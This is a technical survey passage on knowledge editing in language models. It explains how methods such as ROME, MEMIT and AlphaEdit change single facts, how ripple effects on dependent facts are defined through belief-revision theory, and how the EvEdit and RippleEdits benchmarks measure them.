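# Ripple Effects of Single-Fact Edits and Event-Level Consistency in Language Models

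## Facts, edits and the facts that depend on them

Knowledge editing, or model editing, changes what a language model states about a chosen fact without retraining the whole model. A language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting its next token (a word or a piece of one), and it learns many facts from its training text. Some of those facts go out of date, and others were wrong from the start. Retraining a large model to fix a handful of them is very expensive, so researchers have built cheaper methods that target single facts. The better methods do change the targeted fact, but the model may still get facts that depend on it wrong. For example, a model edited to give a footballer's new club may still name his old league.

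Researchers usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, as in (Messi, plays for, Inter Miami). An edit replaces the object o with a new one, o*, which is written (s, r, o) → (s, r, o*). Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call this a modification and distinguish it from an injection, which adds a fact that the model did not have. The difference matters for relations that allow several objects. Messi plays for one club at a time, but a person can have several siblings, so an injected sibling should be added to the existing ones.

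*Event-level Knowledge Editing* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented transfer to show how far one edit can reach. Messi leaves Inter Miami for Inter Milan, so (Messi, plays for, Inter Miami) becomes (Messi, plays for, Inter Milan). He now plays in Italy's Serie A and works in Milan, but his birthplace is still Rosario, Argentina. He was Inter Miami's captain and nobody has named a successor, so the right answer to "Who is the captain of Inter Miami?" becomes "unknown". The new triple mentions neither a league nor a captain. To get to Serie A, the model has to combine the edit with a fact it learned in training, that Inter Milan plays there.

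### How the editing methods work

The simplest method is fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the new statement. An optimizer adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that training sets) until "Inter Milan" becomes the likely continuation of "Lionel Messi plays for". A network trained on one sentence tends to overfit (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021, *Fast Model Editing at Scale*), and it may start giving the new answer where it doesn't belong. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on CounterFact, a standard collection of deliberately false facts. The model gave the new answer 99.9 percent of the time but kept only about 1 percent of its answers to unrelated questions. Newer versions of fine-tuning do better but still disturb unrelated facts. *KLOD* (2026) presents one designed to preserve the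 model's other predictions. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct, it scored 44.75 out of 100 for leaving unrelated facts unchanged, and no competing editing method in that comparison scored higher.

Locate-then-edit methods first look for where the model seems to store the fact. The models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small two-step network, processes each token separately. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested which of these parts matter when GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. They first ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally. They then ran it with noise added to the subject's name, which usually destroyed the answer, and put back internal states from the clean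 run one at a time to see which of them restored "Seattle". Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, the MLPs contributed much more than attention did.

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix W of a middle-layer MLP as a lookup table. A vector k, the key, stands for the subject, and the product Wk gives a value v, which carries what the model recalls about that subject. For the Messi edit, ROME would go through three steps:

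1. Compute an average key k* for "Messi" from a few dozen short texts that end in his name.
2. Search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Inter Milan", with a penalty that keeps its continuation of "Messi is a" close to what it was.
3. Change W so that the key k* now retrieves v*.

The change in the last step has rank one. As *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains, the matrix added to W is a column vector u multiplied by a row vector wᵀ. For any key k, the layer's output therefore moves by u times the number wᵀk, so all shifts lie along the same line and differ only in amount. Messi's key gets the full shift, a key with no overlap with w gets none, and a key that partly overlaps gets something in between. ROME chooses w using statistics on keys from Wikipedia text, to disturb the stored facts as little as possible. Nothing in the procedure refers to Serie A or to the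 captain of Inter Miami, so if those answers change, it is because the rest of the network uses the new value.

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and repeated use severely damages the model. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands at once. It solves a least-squares problem that keeps the total error small over old and new facts, instead of requiring each new key to retrieve its value exactly. It also spreads the edit over several layers, six of them in GPT-J, and each layer closes an equal share of the gap between the model's current representation and the target. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still treats this scheme as representative of the whole family of methods. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT got the new answer right in 96.7 percent of cases, compared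 with 21.0 percent for ROME.

In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) replace the compromise with a constraint. They use 100,000 Wikipedia triples to estimate the keys of facts that should be preserved, then project the weight change onto the null space of those keys. This removes every part of the change that would act on a protected key, so those keys retrieve the same values as before. The proof covers only the sampled keys, so other facts can still be damaged. Even for the sampled keys it is approximate in practice, because the method treats directions that the sample barely uses as if they were empty. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the original editing scores, including a drop from 89.5 to 69.0 in the score for leaving neighboring facts unchanged after 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B. They also continued past the 3,000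 edits of the original tests and found that performance got worse after about 5,000.

Learned editors use a second network to compute the edit. In MEND, by Mitchell and colleagues, this network turns the gradient, the direction in which fine-tuning would push the weights, into a more targeted change. The gradient for a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns has 100 million entries, too many to feed into a small network, but for a single token it is the product of two vectors, and MEND works on those. Its training rewards correct answers to rephrased versions of the edit and penalizes any shift in the model's output on another, randomly chosen question. Yao and colleagues timed ten edits at about half a second with MEND, compared with three minutes for ROME, though MEND's training had taken more than seven hours. MEND learns to edit one particular set of weights, so it deteriorates as edits accumulate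 and the model drifts away from that starting point, as *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) explains. A successor, MALMEN, partly avoids this problem by making thousands of edits at once.

Other methods leave the model's weights unchanged and store the edit outside them. SERAC keeps a list of edits and uses a classifier to decide whether a question falls under one of them. If it does, a separate model answers using the edit; otherwise, the original model answers. In-context editing is simpler because it only places the new fact in the prompt. One version, IKE, adds worked examples of three types, which *MMKE-Bench* (2025) lists as copy, update and retain. The retain examples show the model when to ignore the edit. When many edits are stored, these methods have to retrieve the right one, and *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) names retrieval quality as their main limit.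 *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that edits kept as text are quick to make but slow down answering, while weight edits take longer to make but do not slow down answering.

### Four measures of an edit

Yao and colleagues gave formal definitions of three measures already in use (reliability, generalization and locality) and added portability. Applied to Messi's transfer, they look like this:

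| Measure | What it counts | Example question | Answer that counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Correct answers to the edited question itself | Which club does Lionel Messi play for? | Inter Milan |
| Generalization | Correct answers to rephrasings of it | What team is Messi on? | Inter Milan |
| Locality | Unrelated answers that stay the same | Where was Messi born? | Whatever the model answered before |
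| Portability | Correct answers that require reasoning from the edit | Which league does Messi play in? | Serie A |

Reliability, generalization and portability all measure the proportion of questions on which the edited model's most probable answer matches the expected one, and differ only in the questions used. Locality compares the model's answers before and after the edit without checking whether they are correct, so a model that wrongly gives Buenos Aires as Messi's birthplace both times gets full marks.

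Whether a question is unrelated depends on the edit. Mitchell and colleagues, whose example edit concerned the British prime minister, used "What team does Messi play for?" as their unrelated question. A question about the captaincy of Inter Miami is easy to misclassify. Its subject and relation both differ from those of the edit that changes its answer, so a careless tester could use it as a locality test and mark the model down for answering correctly.

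Yao and colleagues tested portability with questions that used a nickname or other alias for the subject, reversed questions (from the object back to the subject) and questions one reasoning step away, such as the one about the league. For the one-step questions, they first checked that the model had the linking fact. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) includes the same condition in its definition. The condition makes the test fair, because a model that never learned which league Inter Milan plays in cannot work out Messi's new league, even if the edit succeeded.

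The names of these measures vary between papers. Reliability is also called efficacy or, in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), rewrite accuracy, and locality is often called specificity. The same name can also stand for different quantities. On CounterFact, efficacy usually means only that the new object has become more probable than the old one, which can be true even if the model's top answer is neither. Specificity sometimes means plain accuracy on unrelated facts. MEMIT scored only 26.6 percent on this measure after its 10,000 edits, but the unedited model scored 27.0. The locality scores of Ren and colleagues should also be compared with the unedited model's score, which is 15.5 for their reasoning model. A strict count of unchanged answers would give that model 100.

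Even with these caveats, portability is much lower than reliability. In the 2023 tests by Yao and colleagues, GPT-J edited with ROME got the edited fact right 99 percent of the time and the one-step questions right 51 percent of the time. Ren and colleagues used a harder test, in which they applied edits one after another and the model wrote out its answers in full. In that test, AlphaEdit on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 69.5 for reliability and 8.6 for portability.

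### Ripple effects and side effects

Cohen and colleagues, who built the RippleEdits benchmark to test for such failures, call the connected changes a ripple effect. They represent the model's knowledge as a set K of triples. The ripple effect of an edit δ, written R(δ), is the set of triples that the model must add, change or delete so that K matches the world after the edit. For Messi's transfer, R(δ) includes two changes (his league and his place of work), a deletion (Inter Miami's captain) and an addition (Messi in Inter Milan's squad). Because K varies between models, R(δ) can also differ, and a model with no triple for Inter Miami's captain would not need that deletion.

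They call the size of this set, |R(δ)|, the severity of the edit. Moving Rome from Italy to France would be a severe edit, since it would also change the Colosseum's country, presumably the language spoken in the city, and many other facts. Giving the musician Prince another sibling would change far fewer facts. Edits to famous subjects tend to be more severe because the model has more facts about them.

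Other researchers use "ripple effect" to mean almost the opposite. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, define it as a side effect of editing that harms the model's memory of other facts, and write that editing methods aim to "eliminate this ripple effect completely". Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, also use the term for unintended changes, such as when an edit to a political fact alters the model's answer about an unrelated piece of music. They credit the term to Cohen and colleagues and allow that some ripple effects may be helpful. Both papers write R for the unwanted changes, the letter that Cohen and colleagues use for the required ones. A reader who misses this difference could think that a method that "reduces ripple effects" prevents required updates, such as the one to Messi's league.

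From here on, "ripple effect" means the changes in other facts that an edit logically requires, as Cohen and colleagues defined it. A change that the edit does not require is a side effect. If the edited model places Messi in Serie A, that is part of the ripple effect, but if it also gives Milan as his birthplace, that is a side effect.

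## Which facts an edit should change

Working out what else an edit changes requires knowing which old facts still hold. After Messi's transfer, a model could logically keep him in the American league by concluding that Inter Milan now plays there, though nobody takes that option seriously. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) use a harder case in *EVEDIT*, the false statement "the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo". A model that accepts it can no longer hold both that Tokyo is in Japan and that the Eiffel Tower is in France. Keeping the first fact moves the tower to Japan, while keeping the second moves Tokyo to France. Both outcomes are consistent and fit the triple (Eiffel Tower, located in, Tokyo). Most people would choose Japan, but only because they know things about towers and cities that the triple does not contain.

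Descriptions of a perfect edit often don't specify which other facts should change. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), for example, calls for "a coherent counterfactual world" after an edit that moves the French capital to Lyon. Many coherent worlds fit that edit, including some where the French parliament has moved to Lyon and some where it still sits in Paris.

### The deduction anchor and the editing boundary

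Liu and colleagues treat knowledge as a set K of propositions (statements that are true or false) and an edit E as one or more new propositions. They then define three things:

- The deductive closure of a set, written B(·), contains everything that follows logically from it.
- The deduction anchor, here written A, is the part of K that stays fixed while one works out the consequences of the edit.
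- The editing boundary, B(A ∪ E), contains everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together.

Two steps give the edited knowledge set K′:

K_D = {p ∈ K : ¬p ∈ B(A ∪ E)}

K′ = B((K \ K_D) ∪ E)

The first line defines K_D as the set of old facts whose negation lies inside the boundary. The second removes those facts, adds the edit and takes the closure of the result. Suppose the edit is "the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo", the anchor includes "Tokyo is in Japan", and anything in a city is also in that city's country. The boundary then contains "the Eiffel Tower is in Japan", so "the Eiffel Tower is in France" goes into K_D and is removed. If the anchor includes "the Eiffel Tower is in France" instead, "Tokyo is in Japan" is removed.

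There is one condition on the anchor. Nothing that follows from the remaining facts, K \ K_D, may have its negation inside the boundary.

To apply this to a language model, Liu and colleagues count a fact as known if the model gives the right continuation a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is below 0.5. For example, the model should continue "Messi was born in" with "Argentina". They define closure similarly. A statement follows from a set of facts if a model with those facts in its prompt gives the statement a probability of at least 1 − ε. The model used for these deductions need not be the one being edited, so it can be a stronger model.

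### Three theorems about the anchor

The knowledge explosion theorem states that if the condition fails, K′ contains every statement, including that Messi was born in Oslo. This happens because some statement follows from the remaining facts while its negation follows from the anchor and the edit. Both end up in K′, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. The proof works only if the anchor and the edit are consistent with each other, but the theorem does not state this assumption. If they are inconsistent, the boundary contains every statement, so the formula deletes all of K and leaves only the edit and its consequences.

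The other two theorems concern edits that contradict some old fact and also rule out a pair of old facts jointly, without ruling out either one alone. For example, the Eiffel Tower edit allows either "Tokyo is in Japan" or "the Eiffel Tower is in France" to be true, but not both. By the no-anchor theorem, an empty anchor always fails for such edits, because the formula then removes only facts that the edit contradicts individually. Both members of the pair stay, and together they imply that the tower is not in Tokyo, which contradicts the edit and causes the explosion.

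Liu and colleagues also prove that a suitable anchor always exists. They go through a list of the old facts and keep each one that is consistent with the edit and the facts already kept. When only one of two old facts can be kept, they keep whichever comes first in the list. The proof therefore guarantees a consistent outcome but gives no reason to prefer Japan to France.

The max-anchor theorem rules out the opposite extreme, an anchor made of every old fact that, on its own, does not contradict the edit. This anchor includes both members of the pair, so it contradicts the edit and the condition fails. The published proof contains the false statement that the anchor and edit are consistent together, but the theorem still holds. The formula gives the mass deletion described above, not an explosion. Liu and colleagues think most editing research implicitly uses the empty anchor, and they attribute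 the largest anchor to Cohen and colleagues.

If K is deductively closed and the edit refutes an old belief f, the condition requires every other old belief to survive or be reversed, so none can become an open question. To see why, suppose the anchor and the edit leave an old belief u open. Since K contains f, it also contains "f or not u". The formula keeps that statement, because its negation would require u to be in the boundary. It also keeps u, and the two together imply f, which the edit refuted. This makes the condition a poor fit for Inter Miami's captaincy. The old beliefs include that Messi was captain and that each of his teammates was not. After the transfer, the right answer to who is captain is "unknown", but the formula allows only a named successor or a vacant post.

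A real language model cannot give every answer a high probability either, because the probabilities of competing answers sum to one. Liu and colleagues therefore predicted that conflicting facts would push each other below the threshold, shrinking the model's knowledge. To test this, they put the sentence "A is located near to B" in the prompt, where A and B were cities in different countries, and asked for A's country. The models became less certain, and the effect seemed larger in models with stronger reasoning. This result supports the theory only weakly. The sentence does not contradict the old answer, because neighboring cities can lie in different countries, and the test changed only the prompt, not the weights.

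### Do models know what follows from what they know?

The theorems assume that K is deductively closed. Liu and colleagues concede that this may be only approximately true of current models, and later tests suggest that it is far from true. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) asked models questions that combine several facts, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, without letting them write out intermediate steps. They used only questions for which the model knew each fact individually. Large DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered 37 to 64 percent of the questions that combined two facts and at most 12 percent of those that combined four or more. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names, the same models correctly answered at least 94 percent of the questions that combined up to three. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports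 a similar weakness in models trained from scratch. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 percent on two-fact questions, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

Even an unedited model can therefore know that a tower is in Tokyo and that Tokyo is in Japan, and still fail to place the tower in Japan. These results support defining closure by deduction from a prompt, because models deduce much better when the facts are in the prompt. But even then, Kimi got 81 percent of four-fact chains right and only 29 percent of six-fact chains, so the boundary of the closure depends on which model draws the deductions and how long the chain is.

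Closure makes more sense as a standard for beliefs than as a description of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted a closed set of beliefs as what a person is committed to believing, whether or not she has worked it out. On this reading, K′ contains the answers a perfectly edited model would give.

### Belief revision as a standard for edits

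Logicians were working on this problem decades before anyone edited a language model. Their standard theory, AGM, takes its name from the initials of its originators and goes back to *On the logic of theory change* by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985). To accept a new statement p, an agent first gives up the belief that p is false, which is called contraction, and then adds p and its consequences:

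K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Contraction starts from the largest subsets of K that do not imply ¬p. A selection function picks the best of these subsets, and the agent keeps only the beliefs found in all the selected ones. In the Eiffel Tower case, some subsets contain "Tokyo is in Japan", others contain "the Eiffel Tower is in France", and none contains both. An agent who selects only subsets of the first kind comes to believe that the tower is in Japan. An agent who selects some of each kind gives up both beliefs and no longer knows which country the tower is in. Liu and colleagues' condition rules out this second outcome.

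The selection function plays much the same role as the anchor, and logic does not determine either one. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by their usefulness in inquiry, so that an agent gives up a single fact before a law of nature. This ranking helps with some edits, but it is less clear how to rank two geographical facts.

Contraction also requires that the old fact no longer follow from the facts the model retains after an edit. *ThinkEval* (2025) tests this by checking whether a chain of reasoning can still recover the original fact. *DeltaLogic* (2026) avoids the problem of selection by using logic puzzles with explicit premises. It changes one piece of evidence at a time, so the puzzle's rules determine which conclusions should change.

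Even a complete record of a language model's answers would not determine which facts an edit should change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob no longer does and expects her not to. Similarly, the correct answers after an edit could differ between two models that gave the same answers before it.

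The reason for the edit matters as well. Belief revision theorists distinguish learning something new about an unchanged world from learning that the world has changed. Suppose someone knows that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. She can conclude that there is no magazine if she learns that the table holds a book, but not if she learns that somebody has since put a book there. An edit about the Eiffel Tower could correct a mistake about where it has always stood or report that it moved. The triple is the same in both cases, but the tower once stood in Paris only if it moved.

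Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that model editing inherits the unsolved problems of belief revision. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, it could treat both men as American, both as Canadian or both as something else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which one that is. Denying a fact causes the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he or she might live in many other places. Edits also come without a source, so a model cannot judge whether to accept them. Basic AGM belief revision always accepts the new statement, though later variants let an agent reject one that conflicts with a protected core belief.

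Hase and colleagues prefer a Bayesian standard, in which beliefs have probabilities. To test a model against this standard, they generated a corpus covering 100,000 facts, using names and relations from the database Wikidata. In this artificial world, some facts make others more likely. A person's university, for example, makes certain occupations more likely. They trained a small language model with 83 million parameters on the corpus and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences to calculate the probabilities the language model should give after an edit. The edited language model always gave the new fact. But when the edit should have changed the answer to a dependent question, the model answered correctly in only 1 percent of cases. For example, after an edit to Grace Stone Coates's university, her most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but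 the model did not make that change.

These are likely consequences and not logically required ones, so they are not ripple effects in the strict sense. The Bayesian model also makes a choice of anchor. It calculates a person's occupation as

p(occupation | person) = Σ p(occupation | university) · p(university | person),

where the sum runs over universities. The formula has no term for what the corpus directly states about her occupation. It holds the link between universities and occupations fixed and lets the recorded occupation go, which is Bob's way of revising and not Abe's. Someone who thinks that a producer remains a producer wherever she studied would mark many of the model's unchanged answers as correct. The model was also small, and Hase and colleagues note that a larger one might do better. It had trouble with logic even before editing: its average error on the rule that p and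 not-p have probabilities summing to one was 0.22 before the edits and 0.23 after them.

### How an event supplies the anchor

Liu and colleagues propose replacing the bare triple with a description of what happened. If engineers dismantle the Eiffel Tower and rebuild it in Tokyo, Tokyo is still in Japan and the tower once stood in Paris. If France renames Paris "Tokyo", the tower is in a city called Tokyo but never left France. Both events make the same triple true, but they leave different facts unchanged. Neither description lists these anchor facts, so readers infer them from their knowledge of how such events work, including the assumption that an event leaves most things as they were. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a vague description can still leave questions open, and they did not try listing the anchor facts by hand.

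Liu and colleagues tested whether events reduce uncertainty by giving LLaMA2-7B-Chat either the original fact or the event description, then asking it related questions. The model was generally more certain of its answers with the event. This may be partly because the questions came from the event descriptions, which often contain the answers. However, events still had an advantage when the researchers wrote the questions from the triples alone.

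### The EvEdit benchmark and Self-Edit

Liu and colleagues built their benchmark from the 21,918 false facts in CounterFact. They had GPT-3.5 discard the facts that no future event could make true and write an event for each of the remaining 15,157. In one event, the violinist Toko Yasuda takes up the piano in 2024 and prepares a solo concert for 2025. GPT-3.5 also wrote five questions with reference answers for each of 500 randomly sampled events. One of the five answers had to be "I don't know", as it would be for a question about how many hours a day Yasuda practices, which can't be determined from the event description.

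GPT-3.5 thus generated both the events and their consequences, so any mistake in its reasoning becomes part of the answer key. The questions also require little deduction. In the Yasuda example, the description contains the answers to all four answerable questions. Peng and colleagues' ELKEN benchmark focuses more on consequences that the event description doesn't state.

Liu and colleagues' own editing method, Self-Edit, has three steps:

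1. The unedited model writes questions about the event.
2. It answers them with the event description in its prompt, or writes "I don't know" if the description does not settle the matter.
3. Fine-tuning teaches the model to respond to each question by reciting the event and then giving the answer.

The recitation puts the event back into the model's context, and models reason better about text in their context than from memory. But the training answers come from the unedited model and can be wrong. When asked how long Yasuda had played the violin professionally, it answered ten years, but the description doesn't give that figure.

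The scores below, from 2024, show how factually consistent LLaMA2-7B-Chat's sentence completions were with the event, on a scale from 0 to 1. An automatic evaluator assigned the scores, and the event determines the correct completion of each sentence. For ROME and MEMIT, GPT-3.5 first broke each event into triples. The GRACE method stores edits outside the model's original weights.

| Method | One edit | 59 edits |
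|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.324 | 0.304 |
| ROME | 0.331 | not tested |
| MEMIT | 0.334 | not tested |
| GRACE (better setting) | 0.436 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning on the event text | not tested | 0.351 |
| Self-Edit | 0.512 | 0.502 |
| Event in the prompt | 0.726 | 0.426 |

ROME and MEMIT barely improved on the unedited model. Putting a single event's description in the prompt worked best by a wide margin, even though Self-Edit trained the model specifically for this task. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Self-Edit, which had trained the model on 100 events, while the prompt held only one. When the prompt held 59 events, the most that fit into LLaMA2's context window, Self-Edit did better. Models released since accept much longer prompts, so that result is weak evidence about how the two methods compare on them.

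Self-Edit did poorly on the undecidable questions, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.27 for sentence completion and 0.31 for question answering. It failed to answer "I don't know" in about seven in ten of the cases where it should have, and a similar share of the "I don't know" answers it gave were wrong. Even with an event description, the model had not learned the limits of what an edit changes.

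Later work gives stronger evidence that the description itself helps. In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) forced an unedited Qwen-2.5-7B model to begin its answer with a new fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The model then contradicted this fact in 95.6 percent of cases, but in only 6.6 percent when the prompt included a story explaining the change. The high rate without a story is expected, because an unedited model still has the old fact in its weights, so it is weak evidence about edited models.

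The training experiment by Li and colleagues is more informative. A copy of the model reads the story and acts as a teacher, and the edited model learns to match the teacher's answers without seeing the story. Removing the story from this training lowered accuracy on questions that chain two facts from 67.0 to 14.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 75.3 to 62.0 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B. However, the rate at which Qwen contradicted its own answers rose from 5.8 to 54.4 percent. Li and colleagues tested no models larger than 8 billion parameters.

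## Measuring whether an edit reaches connected facts

A test of ripple effects needs an answer key that specifies which facts should change. Most researchers use one of two benchmarks, both drawn from Wikidata. RippleEdits tests each edit with six kinds of questions about related facts. MQuAKE consists of questions that require combining a chain of facts, at least one of which has changed.

### How RippleEdits builds its questions

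Cohen and colleagues sampled three groups of triples:

- The Recent group holds facts that entered or changed in Wikidata within 250 days after July 2022. They are true, and the models of the time had mostly not seen them. For a model trained since then, they may no longer be new.
- For the Random group, the researchers sorted entities into ten bins by the number of triples about them and sampled from every bin.
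- The Popular group has subjects whose Wikipedia page was among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month from 2020 to 2022.

Edits in the Recent group teach the model the new fact unaltered. For the other two groups, the researchers made false facts by replacing a fact's object with one that appears elsewhere with the same relation, for example replacing one spouse or city with another. One such edit changes Bill Gates's spouse to Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina, a sixteenth-century Italian noblewoman.

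The researchers wrote the rules that determine an edit's consequences by hand. They chose 54 relations and listed the other relations that depend on each one. Changing a person's mother, for instance, can also change their siblings, aunts and uncles. Each dependent relation has a rule for computing the new answer from Wikidata. For example, a person's siblings are their mother's other children. Relations missing from the list should keep their old answers. Templates then turn the resulting triples into unfinished sentences for the model to complete.

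The table shows the six criteria on one edit, which gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | Sentence to complete | Correct completion |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | The sibling of Nicholas Carminowe is | Prince |
| Compositionality I | The profession of Prince's sibling is | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records is | Nicholas Carminowe |
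| Subject aliasing | The sibling of Prince Roger Nelson is | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Preservation | The sibling of Prince who is not Nicholas Carminowe is | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | The mother of Prince is | The same as before |

The two compositionality criteria differ in when the model uses the edited fact. In the first, the model starts with the edit and adds a fact about the new object. In the second, it must first identify Prince from the record label he founded and then use the edit. The first four criteria measure the ripple effect and the last two test for side effects, a grouping that *ChainEdit* (2025) also uses.

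The hand-written lists serve as a deduction anchor and have the same problem. Cohen and colleagues treat Prince's mother as a fact that should not change when an edit gives him a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. But they also describe a rule that siblings have the same mother, and by that rule the edit could just as well change Prince's mother to Carminowe's.

All the questions stay within two steps of the edited fact. An edit to the capital of France could therefore change the model's answer about Poland's population without affecting the score. In a manual check of 200 questions, all made sense and 98.5 percent were grammatical.

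Cohen and colleagues give the benchmark's size as 5,000 edits in their abstract, but their table of statistics lists 2,000 Recent, 1,000 Random and 1,000 Popular edits, which total 4,000. The copies in use may be smaller still, since *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) reports 885 Popular edits.

### The 2023 results

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They compared these methods with a simple form of in-context editing, in which the prompt began with "Imagine that" and stated the new fact. They counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the model's next 20 tokens.

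They summarized the weight-editing results as averages of 38 to 66 percent, although one entry in their tables, for ROME on GPT-NeoX, reaches 71.4. In-context editing won nearly every comparison. These are the scores for LLaMA with 7 billion parameters on the Popular group, in percent:

| Criterion | ROME | In-context editing |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Compositionality I | 37.4 | 85.1 |
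| Compositionality II | 16.2 | 67.6 |
| Subject aliasing | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 20.6 | 78.0 |
| Average | 49.4 | 81.3 |

Two criteria on which both methods got full marks inflate ROME's average. Without them, the average drops to 24 percent for ROME and 72 percent for in-context editing. Preservation counts for a sixth of the average but was tested with only about one question for every two Popular edits, compared with nearly eight questions per edit for relation specificity. The model had answered all the relation specificity questions correctly before the edit, so ROME's score there means it spoiled about four in five of the facts it should have left alone.

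Logical generalization was far weaker for well-known subjects. GPT-J edited with ROME scored 53.8 percent on the Random group and 5.5 percent on the Popular group. Cohen and colleagues suspect that this is because edits to popular subjects are more severe, meaning that more facts depend on them. The Recent group complicates that explanation a little, because GPT-J scored only 15.2 percent on it although Recent subjects have on average 32 Wikidata triples and Popular ones 115. But Recent edits have the best-connected objects of the three groups, so the number of dependent facts could still be the cause.

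No weight-editing method was best on every test. Averaged over the three groups on GPT-2, MEND scored highest on logical generalization, with 39.1 percent to ROME's 26.5, but on the first kind of composition it scored 17.0 percent to ROME's 37.9.

The researchers also read 200 wrong answers given after edits for each of six combinations of model and method. Only 10 to 32 percent were the old answer. In the rest, the model abstained, with a phrase like "a mystery", or gave a wrong name or unrelated text. With in-context editing, 71 percent of LLaMA's failures were abstentions. Abstentions seem less harmful than wrong names, but the benchmark scores them the same. That scoring may be why GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did worse than the much smaller LLaMA on logical generalization. In a sample of 100 such questions, GPT-3 abstained on 49 percent and LLaMA on 28 percent.

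### Scores from different sets of questions

For all of these numbers, Cohen and colleagues counted an edit only if the model stated the new fact afterwards, and a question only if the model had answered it correctly beforehand. Both filters are reasonable, since a model that rejected the edit has no new fact to apply to related questions, and one that lacks the linking fact can't draw the conclusion. But together they mean that each pairing of model and method is tested on a different set of edits and questions.

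The filter on prior knowledge kept about a third of the Recent and Random questions for GPT-J, compared with 55 and 74 percent, respectively, for GPT-3. Models that know more are therefore tested on more questions, and probably more obscure ones. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME's scores rise with model size, and the filter may, if anything, have hidden part of that gain.

The researchers excluded GPT-2 and GPT-J from the evaluation of in-context editing because at most 20 percent of the edits would have been testable on those models after filtering. The method's high scores therefore come only from models on which it usually worked.

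The filter on successful edits can also reverse a comparison between methods, because a method that succeeds only on easy edits is graded only on those. A rerun in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) shows this. Masked diffusion models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several passes, rather than writing from left to right. MEMIT, adapted to these models, computes its edit for a fully blank answer, and the edit often stops working once part of a longer name is filled in. Park and Jo correct this by also computing the edit on partly filled answers.

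They made 100 Popular edits, one at a time, on two diffusion models (LLaDA and Dream) and two ordinary ones, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The last column below is the product of the other two. It roughly estimates the share of logical consequences the models got right across all attempted edits, assuming that failed edits produce no correct consequences and that edits succeed equally often with or without a logical generalization question.

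| Model and method | Successful edits | Logical generalization among them | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3, MEMIT | 44% | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5, MEMIT | 99% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| LLaDA, MEMIT | 18% | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| LLaDA, corrected | 58% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Dream, MEMIT | 20% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Dream, corrected | 70% | 0.22 | 0.15 |

The correction more than halved the middle-column scores for logical generalization in both diffusion models, but only because it let harder edits into the count. When Park and Jo compared only the facts that both versions had edited successfully, the difference disappeared, with LLaDA scoring 0.33 either way and Dream 0.50. The check covered just nine facts for LLaDA and eight for Dream, and Park and Jo warn against comparing the remaining scores without accounting for the different subsets. Qwen2.5 has by far the worst score in the middle column, but it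 accepted nearly every edit, and in the last column it matches uncorrected LLaDA.

### Recent RippleEdits scores

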